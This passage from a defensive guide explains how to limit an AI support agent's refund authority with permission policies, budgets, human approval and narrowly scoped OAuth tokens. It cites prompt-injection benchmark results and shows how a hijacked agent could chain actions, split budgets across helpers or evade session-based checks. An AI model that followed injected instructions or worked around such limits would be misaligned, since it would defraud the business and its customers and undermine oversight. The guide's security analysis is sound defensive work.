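Both designs need a first request that is trustworthy and specific, which the support agent often won't have. Dana might tell it to "deal with today's complaints". That instruction is trustworthy, but it doesn't say who should get a refund, and the details are in the customers' messages. A policy derived from Dana's instruction would have to either leave refunds out or permit them in general, while one derived from the complaints would let customers influence what it permits.

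The retailer can still use derived permissions to further restrict what its fixed rules allow. In Progent, an organization can set general rules that stay the same across tasks, and a task's own policy can't allow a call that those rules forbid. For the support agent, a derived policy might remove refunds from a session about delivery dates, but it couldn't raise the £200 limit.

### Experiments with permission limits

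Two of these projects, one by Shi and colleagues and one by Muruaga, measured attacks directly. Both used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work and hides malicious instructions in the data they read. Both also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten scenarios, and Muruaga added InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

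| Source | Test | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Muruaga | AgentDojo: sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| Muruaga | AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Muruaga | AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Muruaga | InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
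| Muruaga | InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The AgentDojo rows use different methods. Shi and colleagues let a real agent read the planted instructions, so some attacks failed because the model ignored them. Their main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the drop from 39.9% in the GPT-4o tests overstates the benefit for an agent that already resists most attacks. Muruaga instead inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, which tests what happens after a model has failed, regardless of which model it is.

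Shi and colleagues report that Progent kept completion of ordinary tasks at about the same level. In Muruaga's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. Completion of banking tasks, the closest match to refunds, fell from 68.8% to 50.0% in the stricter setting, a relative drop of more than a quarter.

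Muruaga found that the checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of decisions on an idle laptop, excluding network delays and the model's running time. A retailer whose issuer runs on another server would wait longer, but probably much less than it waits for Dana to respond.

Muruaga also compared the two systems using handwritten Progent policies. Both stopped every attack in the available domains and completed similar shares of the banking and office tasks. The comparison used an older version of Progent without the solver check, and Muruaga created one of the systems, but the results suggest that carefully written rules matter more than which of the two systems enforces them.

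Zhu and colleagues used synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, to compare the permissions MiniScope chose with those language models chose. Commercial models found the minimal set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Veski and colleagues found that CAPMAS retrieved a perfect set of permissions for about 90% of requests, within 17 milliseconds, in systems with more than 3,100 operations. Narrowing a token was 30 times faster than a new exchange under RFC 8693. Neither study shows how often an attacker could misuse the permissions that remain.

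The 60.4% figure matters most to the retailer because those attacks needed only one harmful action, of a kind the agent already had permission to perform. Muruaga's system checks types of action and leaves the details of each call to other controls. MiniScope also doesn't stop extra calls within a scope the user has granted. Progent can restrict arguments such as the amount, but Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. If a customer lies about a broken lamp and the agent requests a £45 refund, all four designs could let it through.

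### When allowed refunds add up

Suppose a hijacked agent requests ten refunds of £50. Each is within both limits and none needs approval, but together they cost £500. The policy above checks each request separately, so the issuer would grant all ten tokens.

The simplest fix is a budget. If *H* is the total the issuer has already authorized today, *x* is the new amount and *L* is the daily limit, the issuer grants the request only if:

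*H* + *x* ≤ *L*

In Rego, the retailer could add this line to `within_limits`:

```rego
input.history.refunded_today + input.amount <=
  data.agents[input.agent].daily_limit
```

With a daily limit of £300, the first six refunds would succeed and the seventh would fail. An attacker could still take £300, so the retailer might also apply the £50 approval threshold to each customer's total over the past month. The second £50 refund to the same customer would then go to Dana. The daily limit would still protect against an attacker with many customer accounts.

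The issuer has to update *H* as part of the decision. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together when the agent has £50 left, both could pass the check before the issuer records either. Muruaga's safety proof for combinations of actions also assumes that the system decides requests one at a time.

The budget must also carry over from one session to the next. Muruaga tested his own system against 24 attack variants designed to get around it, and it blocked 23. The other succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it out in the next, because the system keeps a separate history for each session. Zhu and Wang count together all grants that share an issuer, a policy version and an ultimate controller, so a new grant doesn't reset the count. The retailer could similarly count refunds by agent, employee and customer, whichever token the agent used.

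An agent can also multiply its budget by passing work to other agents. If the support agent has £300 left and gives two helpers £300 each, the three can spend £900 in total. The agent-coordination software described in *Concordat* (2026) prevents this by subtracting each helper's allowance from the parent agent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative one. The refund policy's `input.amount > 0` line prevents a similar exploit, in which a refund of −£500 would make room in the daily budget.

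A budget doesn't help when the danger comes from combining two different actions. Suppose the support agent could also change the card on an order. Card changes and refunds are both routine, but an agent that does both can send the money to a thief, even though the refund policy requires the "original payment card". Muruaga handles this with a list of forbidden combinations. Once the agent has changed a card, the system refuses a refund in the same session. It can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a confidential file, copying it into a new document and then sending the copy.

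These lists were short in Muruaga's tests, with three to nine forbidden pairs per domain and up to eight longer sequences. But removing just one pair from the InjecAgent list raised successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The rules can also block legitimate work, such as a refund for a customer whose old card has expired. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, identify limits on accumulated actions as one of the field's main unresolved gaps.

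### What human approval adds

Dana can judge things that the retailer can't easily put in a rule, such as whether a customer's story makes sense. Zhu and colleagues describe four ways that existing agents use this kind of judgment:

- **Every call.** Claude asks before each call to a custom tool server and shows the function and its arguments.
- **High-risk calls only.** OpenAI's Codex runs low-risk operations automatically and asks about others, such as network access.
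- **Once, at the start.** A user who connects Gmail to ChatGPT approves a set of permissions, and later calls go ahead without further questions.
- **Never.** People who build their own agents may configure the permissions themselves and add no prompts.

Asking the user to approve every call gives them the most chances to catch a mistake, but Zhu and colleagues warn that it leads to decision fatigue. One study in Rashidi's survey reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions.

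There is little evidence on how well people review these requests. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope would ask for confirmation 18–60% of the time, depending on the type of user. This figure doesn't measure how often people approve, and the design assumes that users decide correctly. Muruaga simulated the approver, and Shi and colleagues assumed a careful one who would never allow unrestricted money transfers or accept a malicious address. None of these results can confirm or measure the reflexive clicking that NIST warns about.

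Shi and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, an approver who accepts everything. Attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded only 1.0% of the time, compared with 39.9% without Progent. The careful approver reduced the rate to zero, so the rules accounted for nearly all of the improvement in that benchmark. Approval may matter more for refunds, because in the hardest cases the request fits every rule and the customer is lying.

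Even real approval rates would be hard to interpret. If one request in 200 is fraudulent, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. The retailer could learn much more about how carefully Dana reviews requests by occasionally sending her harmless test requests that she should refuse, such as a refund for an order the customer never paid for, and recording the share she refuses.

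She also needs to see the details in the orders service's signed challenge, the price paid, the customer's delivery and refund records, and the agent's explanation, labeled as the agent's. Her answer must apply only to what she saw, so Muruaga's approval tokens work once and only for the exact action. *Concordat* lets the model request approval but not answer the request.

The number of approval requests matters as much as their content. If Dana's agent handled 50 tasks a day and asked about 18–60% of them, she would get 9 to 30 prompts. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo, because it automatically applied every update that narrowed permissions. The first percentage is a share of tasks and the second is a share of policy updates, so they aren't directly comparable, but both systems reduce interruptions by deciding routine cases without a person.

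The retailer can do the same by using fixed rules to decide every request they can cover. Dana shouldn't see the £250 request, because her approval couldn't make it valid. She also doesn't need to see each refund of £50 or less, provided the budgets limit the total loss. Some products avoid prompts by removing access altogether. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Codex, which has network access off by default.

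Muruaga proposes a score for handling a wider range of operations. Each action gets three values from 0 to 1, for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. The system calculates a weighted sum of these values and requires approval if it exceeds a threshold. With weights of one third each, a refund with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 would score 0.5, while reading an order, with values of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, would score 0.2. A threshold of 0.4 would send only the refund to Dana for approval. The organization chooses the values, weights and threshold, so it should check how many approval prompts they produce before relying on people to answer them.

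## Limiting what an escalation token can do

When the issuer approves the refund, it knows the order, the amount, the card and the agent. The orders service knows only what it receives in the request and the token, so it can't enforce a limit that the issuer left out. For the £120 refund, the issuer could create this token:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.retailer.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
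  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "iat": 1790000120,
  "exp": 1790000180,
  "jti": "token-c93e",
  "scope": "orders:refund",

  "aud": "https://orders.retailer.example/api",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "refund",
      "actions": ["create"],
      "locations": ["https://orders.retailer.example/api/orders/4417"],
      "amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "120.00" },
      "destination": "original payment card"
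    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<fingerprint of the agent's public key>" },
  "txn": "refund-7d1c"
}
```

With only the claims above the blank line, the token would permit refunds of any amount on any order, at every service that accepts the scope `orders:refund`, until it expired after 60 seconds. The four claims below the line limit it to the refund that Dana approved. The table shows what a thief with a copy of the token, or a customer who has hijacked the agent, could still do as the issuer adds each claim.

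| Claim added | Thief with a copy | Customer who has hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| none | any refund, at any service that accepts the scope | the same |
| `aud` | any refund at the orders service | the same |
| `authorization_details` | repeated refunds of up to £120 on order 4417, to the original card | the same |
| `cnf` | nothing without the agent's key | repeated refunds of up to £120 on order 4417, to the original card |
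| `txn`, with a record of use | nothing without the agent's key | one refund of up to £120 on order 4417, to the original card |

Every entry depends on services checking the claim. Under the JWT standard, recipients ignore claims they don't recognize, so an outdated service would probably accept the token without enforcing the limit or reporting an error.

### One service

Suppose the retailer's wholesale branch runs a separate orders service with the same scope names. Someone who broke into the retail service could collect the refund tokens it receives and use them at the wholesale one. The `aud` claim prevents this only if the wholesale service rejects tokens meant for other services. The retail service can't make this check because the misdirected request never reaches it.

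The agent asks for this restriction with the `resource` parameter in its exchange request. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (IETF RFC 8707, 2020), the standard that defines the parameter, recommends but doesn't require that the issuer limit the token to the named service. The agent might not notice if the restriction is missing. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026) proposes that the issuer return the resource along with the token. The agent could then discard a token for the wrong service before sending it anywhere.

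A token's audience is a poor way to limit which order the agent can refund. In an example from RFC 8707, the client names the base address of an API so that its token works at all of the API's endpoints. A token for the base address of the orders API would likewise work for every order.

### One order and one amount

The order number and amount go in `authorization_details`. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) recommends that the issuer put the approved details in the token if it is a JWT.

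Each object in `authorization_details` must have a `type`, which determines its other fields. The RFC suggests a few common fields, including `actions` and `locations`, and API designers can add their own. In the refund token, `amount` and `destination` are the retailer's fields, so the retailer must define them. It might define `value` as a maximum, which would let the agent refund £100 if the customer kept part of the order.

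A single object requests every combination of the values in its common fields, just as an exchange request asks for every listed scope at every listed service. An agent that needs to refund order 4417 and cancel order 4418 should therefore send two objects, because one object covering both would also request permission to cancel 4417 and refund 4418.

The issuer must reject an object with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field. If the agent misspells `destination`, it gets the error `invalid_authorization_details` instead of a token that could send the money to any card. The type's definition can also let the issuer fill in fields itself. For example, the issuer could take the card from the order's record, so the agent wouldn't need to specify it.

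The orders service has to enforce these details by comparing them with the order number, amount and card in the refund request. If it checks only `scope`, a hijacked agent can use Dana's approval of £120 to refund any amount.

Lodderstedt and colleagues offer no general method for comparing authorization details, because each API defines what its fields mean. Permission to write includes permission to read in some APIs but not in others. Amounts also need a comparison rule, since `120` and `120.00` are equal amounts but different strings. In the individual draft *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, Kumar (2026) recommends an unambiguous amount with a currency instead of a bare number. Otherwise one program might write 120 to mean pounds and another might read it as pence.

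### One agent's key

The `cnf` (confirmation) claim makes the refund token sender-constrained, meaning it works only for a party that proves it has a particular key. Kumar considers bearer tokens especially hazardous for agents because agents may pass data through tools, logs, prompts and other programs. The draft therefore requires both an audience and a sender constraint.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), describe a method that uses ordinary HTTP headers:

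1. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. It attaches a proof to its exchange request. The proof is a small JWT that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
3. The issuer checks the proof and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's `cnf` claim. It returns the token with the `token_type` `DPoP` instead of `Bearer`.
4. The agent sends its refund request with the token and a new proof.
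5. The orders service checks the new proof and compares its key with the fingerprint in the token.

The proof in step 4 contains these claims:

```json
{
  "jti": "proof-a81d",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://orders.retailer.example/api/orders/4417/refunds",
  "iat": 1790000125,
  "ath": "<hash of the refund token>"
}
```

`htm` and `htu` are the HTTP method and address, so a copied proof won't work at a different address. `ath` ties the proof to one token. The proof doesn't cover the request body, where the agent puts the amount and the card. HTTPS normally protects the body in transit, but if an attacker changed it, `authorization_details` would still limit the refund to £120 on the original card.

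A thief who copies only the token can't create a new proof, but a hijacked agent can because it can use the key. Keeping the key in secure hardware prevents an attacker from copying it, but Fett and colleagues note that malicious code inside the client can still sign with it. Such code could also prepare proofs with future timestamps and send them elsewhere for later use. An attacker gains little from this with a 60-second refund token, because nobody can prepare a proof before the token exists. For longer-lived tokens, a service can require each proof to include a value that the service recently chose.

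Mutual TLS (RFC 8705) achieves the same result with a certificate. The agent presents the certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the orders service checks it against the fingerprint in the token's `cnf` claim. There is no separate proof to steal, and the connection protects the whole request. Browser applications can't easily use certificates this way, which is one reason DPoP exists. The retailer's agent runs on a server and calls the retailer's own service, so mutual TLS would suit it if the retailer can manage the certificates. DPoP is likely to be easier for an agent on an employee's laptop.

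Both methods can fail without an error. A service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the refund token as an ordinary bearer token. A service that supports both bearer and DPoP tokens must refuse a DPoP token without a proof. The agent also has to check `token_type`, because `Bearer` means the issuer didn't tie the token to the agent's key.

### One use

The agent could still send the same refund token twice, each time with a new proof. The `jti` value in a proof lets the orders service detect a reused proof, but not a reused token. To prevent a second payment, the service has to record the token's `txn` value and refuse to pay again if a later request has the same value.

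The token's own `jti` would be a weaker choice than `txn`. If a network failure led the issuer to create a second token for the same approval, the two tokens would have different `jti` values, but the customer would still get only one refund if both tokens carried the same `txn` value.

Storing the used values is rarely difficult. At 100 refunds a second, a service that remembered each value for 60 seconds would hold 6,000 of them. The harder problem is that a large service usually runs as several instances, which are copies that divide the incoming requests. If each instance keeps its own list, a hijacked agent can send its token to two of them at once, and each will pay £120. Fett and colleagues, writing about proofs, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues, writing about transaction tokens, both call a strict single-use check very strong protection but concede that it may not be feasible when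 instances share no state.

A shared list isn't enough if an instance looks up the `txn` value and then writes it in a separate step, because two instances could both look before either writes. The retailer can avoid this by storing `txn` in the database that records refunds and configuring the database to reject duplicates. The service would add the refund and its `txn` value together, so a second attempt would fail before any money moved. Alternatively, the retailer could route all requests about order 4417 to the same instance.

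An honest agent may also need to repeat a request. If the connection drops after the service pays the refund, the agent gets no confirmation that the customer received the money. It should retry with the same token and a new proof, and the service should return the stored result of the first attempt. If the service returned an error instead, the agent could ask Dana for another approval, under a new `txn` value, and refund the customer twice.

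### Transaction tokens inside the company

To make the refund, the orders service may have to call a payments program and a program that prints receipts. It can use a transaction token to pass the limits on to them. In the format of Tulshibagwale and colleagues, the claims could be:

```json
{
  "iat": 1790000126,
  "exp": 1790000156,
  "aud": "retailer.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "txn": "refund-7d1c",
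  "scope": "orders:refund",
  "req_wl": "orders-gateway.retailer.example",
  "tctx": {
    "order": "4417",
    "amount": "120.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "destination": "original payment card",
    "price_paid": "120.00"
  },
  "rctx": {
    "req_ip": "192.0.2.10"
  }
}
```

- `scope` gives the purpose of the transaction as narrowly as possible, in the company's internal vocabulary.
- `txn` is the transaction identifier. This example assumes that the Transaction Token Service carries over the value from the refund token.
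- `tctx` holds details that stay fixed as the token passes from one program to the next.
- `rctx` describes the circumstances of the request, such as the caller's IP address or login method.
- `req_wl` identifies the workload that requested the token, here the gateway in front of the orders service.

The gateway sends proposed contents for `tctx` and `rctx`, but the Transaction Token Service determines what to include. It can copy a value, derive one or add its own. In the draft's share-trading example, it adds the customer's VIP status. For the refund, it could look up `price_paid` itself so that the payments program doesn't rely on the gateway's figure.

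`tctx` and `rctx` are only recommended, so a valid transaction token may contain no amount. The payments program would then receive permission to refund but no £120 limit. The retailer should require `tctx` for refunds and make the payments program reject tokens that lack it.

A transaction token also lacks two of the refund token's protections. Its audience is the retailer's whole internal domain instead of one service, and the format doesn't require a sender constraint. Each program passes the token on unchanged, and the draft states that the token "is not resistant to replay attacks". An attacker who controlled the receipt printer could send its token to the payments program and try to trigger a second refund.

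The payments program can check `txn` for reuse, but it should record the operation along with the identifier. It could receive the same token once to verify the card and again to pay, and a check on the identifier alone might block the payment. The program should also check which program is calling. The draft forbids workloads from using a transaction token to prove their identity, so callers need a separate credential, such as a certificate for mutual TLS. The payments program could then accept refund requests from the orders service and refuse them from the receipt printer.

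### Narrowing a token without the issuer

Only an issuer can create a narrower version of the tokens described so far. Some other formats let the holder add restrictions itself, so an agent can pass part of its authority to a helper without calling the issuer again.

Macaroons, a design from 2014, do this with a chain of fingerprints:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the issuer's secret key, *id* identifies the token and *c*ᵢ is the restriction added at step *i*. HMAC combines a key and a message into a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. The agent receives *s*₀ but not *k*. To restrict the token to order 4417, it computes *s*₁ from *s*₀ and that restriction, then gives its helper only *s*₁. The helper can add another restriction, but it can't recover *s*₀ to remove the first. The service needs *k* to recompute the chain and verify the token, so every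 service that verifies macaroons could also forge them.

Biscuit, a newer token format, avoids this by using public-key signatures. A holder can append signed blocks with further restrictions, and the service can verify them without knowing any secret. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which builds on Biscuit by adding identities for agents and rules for sending the tokens over MCP and other protocols. If the agent's token permits refunds of up to £200 for 30 minutes, the agent could append a block that limits refunds to £120 on order 4417 and pass the restricted token to a helper. The simplest of the protocol's three policy profiles covers only tools, budgets, delegation depth and expiry, so the restriction to one order would need a more expressive profile.

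Offline narrowing, like any attenuation, can only reduce a token's authority, so an agent still needs the issuer for an upgrade. Narrowing protects against the helper but not against a hijacked agent, which can skip the narrowing and use its broader token directly.

Prakash measured the cost of the protocol in two programming languages. Compact tokens are ordinary JWTs for a single step, and chained tokens use Biscuit:

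| Token | Size | Verification in Rust | Verification in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 356 bytes | 0.049 ms | 0.189 ms |
| Chained, no delegation | 444–520 bytes | 0.188 ms | 0.110 ms |
| Chained, five delegations | 2,196–2,448 bytes | 0.745 ms | 0.447 ms |

The figures are averages over 1,000 runs for compact tokens and 100 for chained ones, on one Apple M3 Max computer. In a separate test over HTTP on one machine, a tool call took 0.301 ms without authentication, 0.523 ms with a compact token and 0.481 ms with a chained one. When two agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 2.35 ms of the 2,749 ms total, averaged over 10 runs.

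These results show that the cryptography takes little time, but they don't show how much time a company would save by avoiding the issuer, because the HTTP test didn't cross a real network and none of the tests included OAuth for comparison. Even the 30-fold speedup over a new exchange in the CAPMAS tests would hardly matter for a refund that waits minutes for Dana, though it could matter for an agent that passes hundreds of small tasks to helpers.

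Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six. The other two violated a limit on delegation depth and a requirement to give a reason for each delegation, which ordinary JWTs don't impose. The replay test used an expired token, and the paper acknowledges that a token can be replayed until it expires. The budget in a token is a fixed limit that doesn't go down with each refund, so the orders service would still need its own record of earlier refunds.

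The retailer could combine the two approaches. If Dana approved ten refunds together, the issuer could create one token for all ten, and the agent could narrow it to a single refund for each helper. The issuer would increase the agent's authority once, and each helper could make only its assigned refund.

### Keeping the token away from the agent

The retailer can also keep the refund token out of the agent's hands. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent that chooses an action and the runtime that holds the credentials may be separate. A proxy could handle the refund in four steps:

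1. The agent sends the order number, amount and destination to the proxy, without a refund token.
2. The proxy authenticates the agent and carries out the token exchange.
3. The proxy signs the DPoP proof and calls the orders service.
4. The proxy returns the result to the agent but keeps the token.

If a credential vault stores a secret and then hands it to the agent, the agent can leak it. Some vaults can now replace stored secrets with short-lived identities. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of HashiCorp's Vault 1.21, which supports SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software. A SPIFFE identity authority checks properties of a program before issuing it a credential. This removes a permanent password from the agent's files, but the credential shows only which program is running, not what it will do next.

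With the limits above, a thief can do little with a leaked refund token. Stealing both the agent's private key and the credential it uses at the issuer is much more serious, because the thief can then request new tokens. A proxy is useful mainly because it keeps these two secrets where the language model can't read them.

The proxy doesn't stop a hijacked agent from requesting a refund, and it can become a confused deputy if it accepts instructions from any program on the network. It is an attractive target, since an attacker who controls it can act as every agent it serves. If it uses one key for all of them, `cnf` no longer distinguishes the support agent from the marketing agent. The retailer should give each agent its own key inside the proxy and keep the agent's name in `act`. For refunds, the proxy is probably worth the extra work, because the retailer can secure one small proxy more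 easily than every file, log and prompt an agent might touch.

### The cost of fine detail

A detailed token takes more work than a scope. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, an organization has to define each type of authorization detail, publish the types it supports and decide how to show them to users. The services also need code to process them. An agent from another company may not know which fields to send, because RFC 9396 lets an issuer list its type names but provides no metadata describing them. The IETF draft on RAR metadata would let clients discover this metadata instead of relying on separate agreements.

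There are probably too many agent tools for anyone to write a careful type definition for each. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Narrow tokens also require more exchanges. An agent that makes 40 refunds needs 40 tokens instead of one. The issuer could put several refunds in one token as separate objects, but a hijacked agent could then make all of those refunds, and the orders service would have to track the use of each object separately.

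Many services can't enforce `authorization_details`. If the retailer's outside payment provider supports only the scope `payments:write`, it would ignore the details and wouldn't enforce the £120 limit. The retailer could enforce the limit at a proxy that holds the broad credential, provided the agent has no other route to the provider. Some services don't check for a token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found that every one lacked authentication.

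The same problem can arise inside the retailer while it is updating the orders service. An old instance might accept the scope `orders:refund` and permit a refund of any amount. If detailed tokens had a new scope name, such as `orders:refund-limited`, old instances would refuse them until the retailer updated those instances.

The extra work is justified for refunds, because changing the amount or the card changes how much money the company can lose. The case is less clear for reading orders, because a separate token for every order would limit which customers' data a thief could see but require an exchange for each lookup. A reasonable compromise is a baseline token that covers only the orders in the agent's current queue, if the orders service can check that list.

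## Expiry, renewal and revocation

Dana's refund has five time limits. The refund token lasts 60 seconds, while the baseline token, the challenge, her approval and the refund itself each have their own limit, and a sensible limit for one can be far too long for another.

### Five clocks

| Clock | Starts when | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline token | the issuer creates it | one hour | the agent may renew it while Dana's own session lasts |
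| Challenge | the orders service signs it | 300 seconds | the issuer refuses a late challenge, and the agent has to attempt the refund again |
| Approval | the issuer asks Dana | 300 seconds | her answer counts only for this refund and lapses when the time runs out |
| Escalation token | the issuer creates it | 60 seconds | the agent can't renew it, and a replacement requires a current approval |
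| Operation | the orders service accepts the refund request | 30 seconds | the service cancels a refund that it hasn't sent to the payment provider in time |

Only the 60 seconds is a fixed part of the example. The other limits are reasonable starting values that the retailer could change.

Using the times from the earlier examples, and counting from the moment the orders service signs the challenge, the refund runs like this:

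| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| −1,500 | The issuer creates the baseline token. |
| 0 | The agent attempts the refund, and the orders service signs a challenge. |
| 5 | The issuer accepts the challenge and asks Dana. |
| 118 | Dana approves. |
| 120 | The support application polls, and the issuer creates the refund token. |
| 125 | The agent repeats its request, and the orders service accepts it. |
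| 126 | The gateway gets a transaction token that lasts 30 seconds. |
| 128 | The payment provider makes the refund. |
| 156 | The transaction token expires. |
| 180 | The refund token expires. |
| 300 | The challenge expires. |
| 2,100 | The baseline token expires. |

The agent needed the refund token for only five seconds, so a 60-second limit leaves room for a slow connection and a retry. The limit didn't include the almost two minutes Dana took to answer.

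The time limits can add up. In the slowest case, the issuer gets the challenge just before it expires, Dana answers in the last second allowed, and the agent uses the token in the last second before it expires. The payment then happens almost 11 minutes after the orders service described the refund, and the order may have changed in the meantime.

The refund can also finish after its token expires. The orders service checks the token when it accepts the request, so a payment that starts at second 179 and finishes at second 185 is still authorized. The 30-second limit on the operation stops a refund from waiting in a queue for hours and then going through on an old approval.

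### When the original token ends

Suppose the retailer revokes the baseline token at second 121. The refund token, which the issuer created at second 120, may keep working until second 180. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the tokens. The new token's expiry may depend on the old one's, but renewing the old token doesn't normally extend the new one. Revoking the old token ends the new one only if the deployment is set up to do that.

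The retailer should treat expiry and revocation differently. If the baseline token has ten seconds left when Dana approves, nothing is wrong, and limiting the refund token to those ten seconds might make it fail needlessly. But if the retailer revokes the baseline token because someone stole it, every token the agent obtained with it is suspect.

The transaction token draft also lets a new token outlive the token exchanged for it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues expect transaction tokens to last for minutes or less, and the token in their example lasts six minutes. They recommend that the issuing service consider whether the short lifetime and the tie to one transaction make up for the later expiry.

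The danger is a chain of tokens in which each one extends the last. The draft's ban on exchanging expired tokens doesn't prevent this, because a program can ask for a replacement just before each expiry. The retailer can set a final deadline, *D*, when it first authorizes the transaction. If *L* is the normal lifetime, the issuer then calculates each new expiry time as:

*expiry* = min(*now* + *L*, *D*)

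The issuer has to keep *D* in its records or copy it unchanged into each replacement token. For the refund, *D* could be second 305, when Dana's approval expires. A replacement token issued at second 290 would last 15 seconds.

### How long a stolen token is useful

A thief can use a stolen bearer token until it expires or services start refusing it. The average length of this period depends on the token's lifetime, *L*, and the time from the theft until revocation takes effect, *d*. This delay includes the time it takes to notice the theft and the time it takes for the revocation to reach every service.

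Suppose the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life. The time left before expiry, *R*, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *L*, and the thief has min(*R*, *d*) seconds. The chance that the token hasn't expired *t* seconds after the theft is 1 − *t*/*L*. If *d* is no greater than *L*, the mean exposure is the sum of those chances over the time before revocation:

∫₀ᵈ (1 − *t*/*L*) d*t* = *d* − *d*²/(2*L*)

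If *d* is greater than *L*, the token always expires before revocation takes effect, so the mean is *L*/2.

Assume that the retailer needs ten minutes to notice a theft and another minute to inform its services, so *d* is 660 seconds:

| Token lifetime | Mean exposure with expiry alone | Mean exposure with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| one hour | 1,800 seconds | about 600 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 450 seconds | 418 seconds |
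| five minutes | 150 seconds | 150 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |

Revocation cuts the exposure of a one-hour token by two thirds but does not shorten that of a five-minute token. The retailer would have to detect the theft and notify its services in less than five minutes for revocation to improve on expiry. A 60-second response would reduce the five-minute token's mean exposure from 150 seconds to 54.

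Revocation matters most for credentials that last for months. With expiry alone, a thief could use a 90-day refresh token for 45 days on average. If the retailer could revoke it in 11 minutes, the thief could use it for only about that long on average.

The formula measures exposure time, not damage. A program that steals a refund token may need only one second to use it, so limiting mean exposure to 30 seconds gives little protection. The single-use check does more to limit the loss. Exposure time matters more when the thief wants to copy a large amount of data, because every extra minute exposes more records.

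The assumption about timing can also overstate or understate the exposure. A token found in last week's log has already expired. Malicious code that waits for each new token gets it at the start of its life, so the exposure is the smaller of *L* and *d*, which for the five-minute token means 300 seconds instead of 150. If that code keeps copying new tokens, the retailer has to remove it to end the thief's access, because shorter lifetimes won't.

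### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from companies that had installed Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Companies had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. Most of the dates below come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google.

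| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder gets into Salesloft's GitHub account and studies its systems. |
| August 8 | The earliest known attack on Salesforce data with the stolen tokens takes place. |
| August 9 | The thieves use Drift's email integration to read mail from a few Google Workspace accounts. |
| August 18 | The Salesforce thefts continue until at least this date. |
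| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens. |
| August 28 | Google confirms the email theft, revokes the tokens for that integration and warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised. |

The first row comes from Salesloft's update, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. According to the update, the intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. One was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23, three days after the revocation.

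Twelve days passed between the first known attack and the revocation on August 20, so *d* was at least that long. Shorter-lived access tokens alone probably wouldn't have ended the theft sooner, because the thieves also had refresh tokens. According to Google, the last attack on Salesforce data came two days before the revocation, so the revocation may have prevented further thefts without interrupting the known ones.

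Revoking Drift's tokens also couldn't recover the stolen data. Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted credentials, and report that the thieves searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Revocation had no effect on those credentials, so each customer had to find them in its own records and replace them.

Requiring an upgrade for dangerous actions would have helped only a little here, because the thieves mostly read data, which a baseline token normally allows. A baseline token that covered only a few current customers would have limited the theft more. Sender-constrained tokens would have too, unless the thieves could also use Drift's key.

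### Government advice on short-lived credentials

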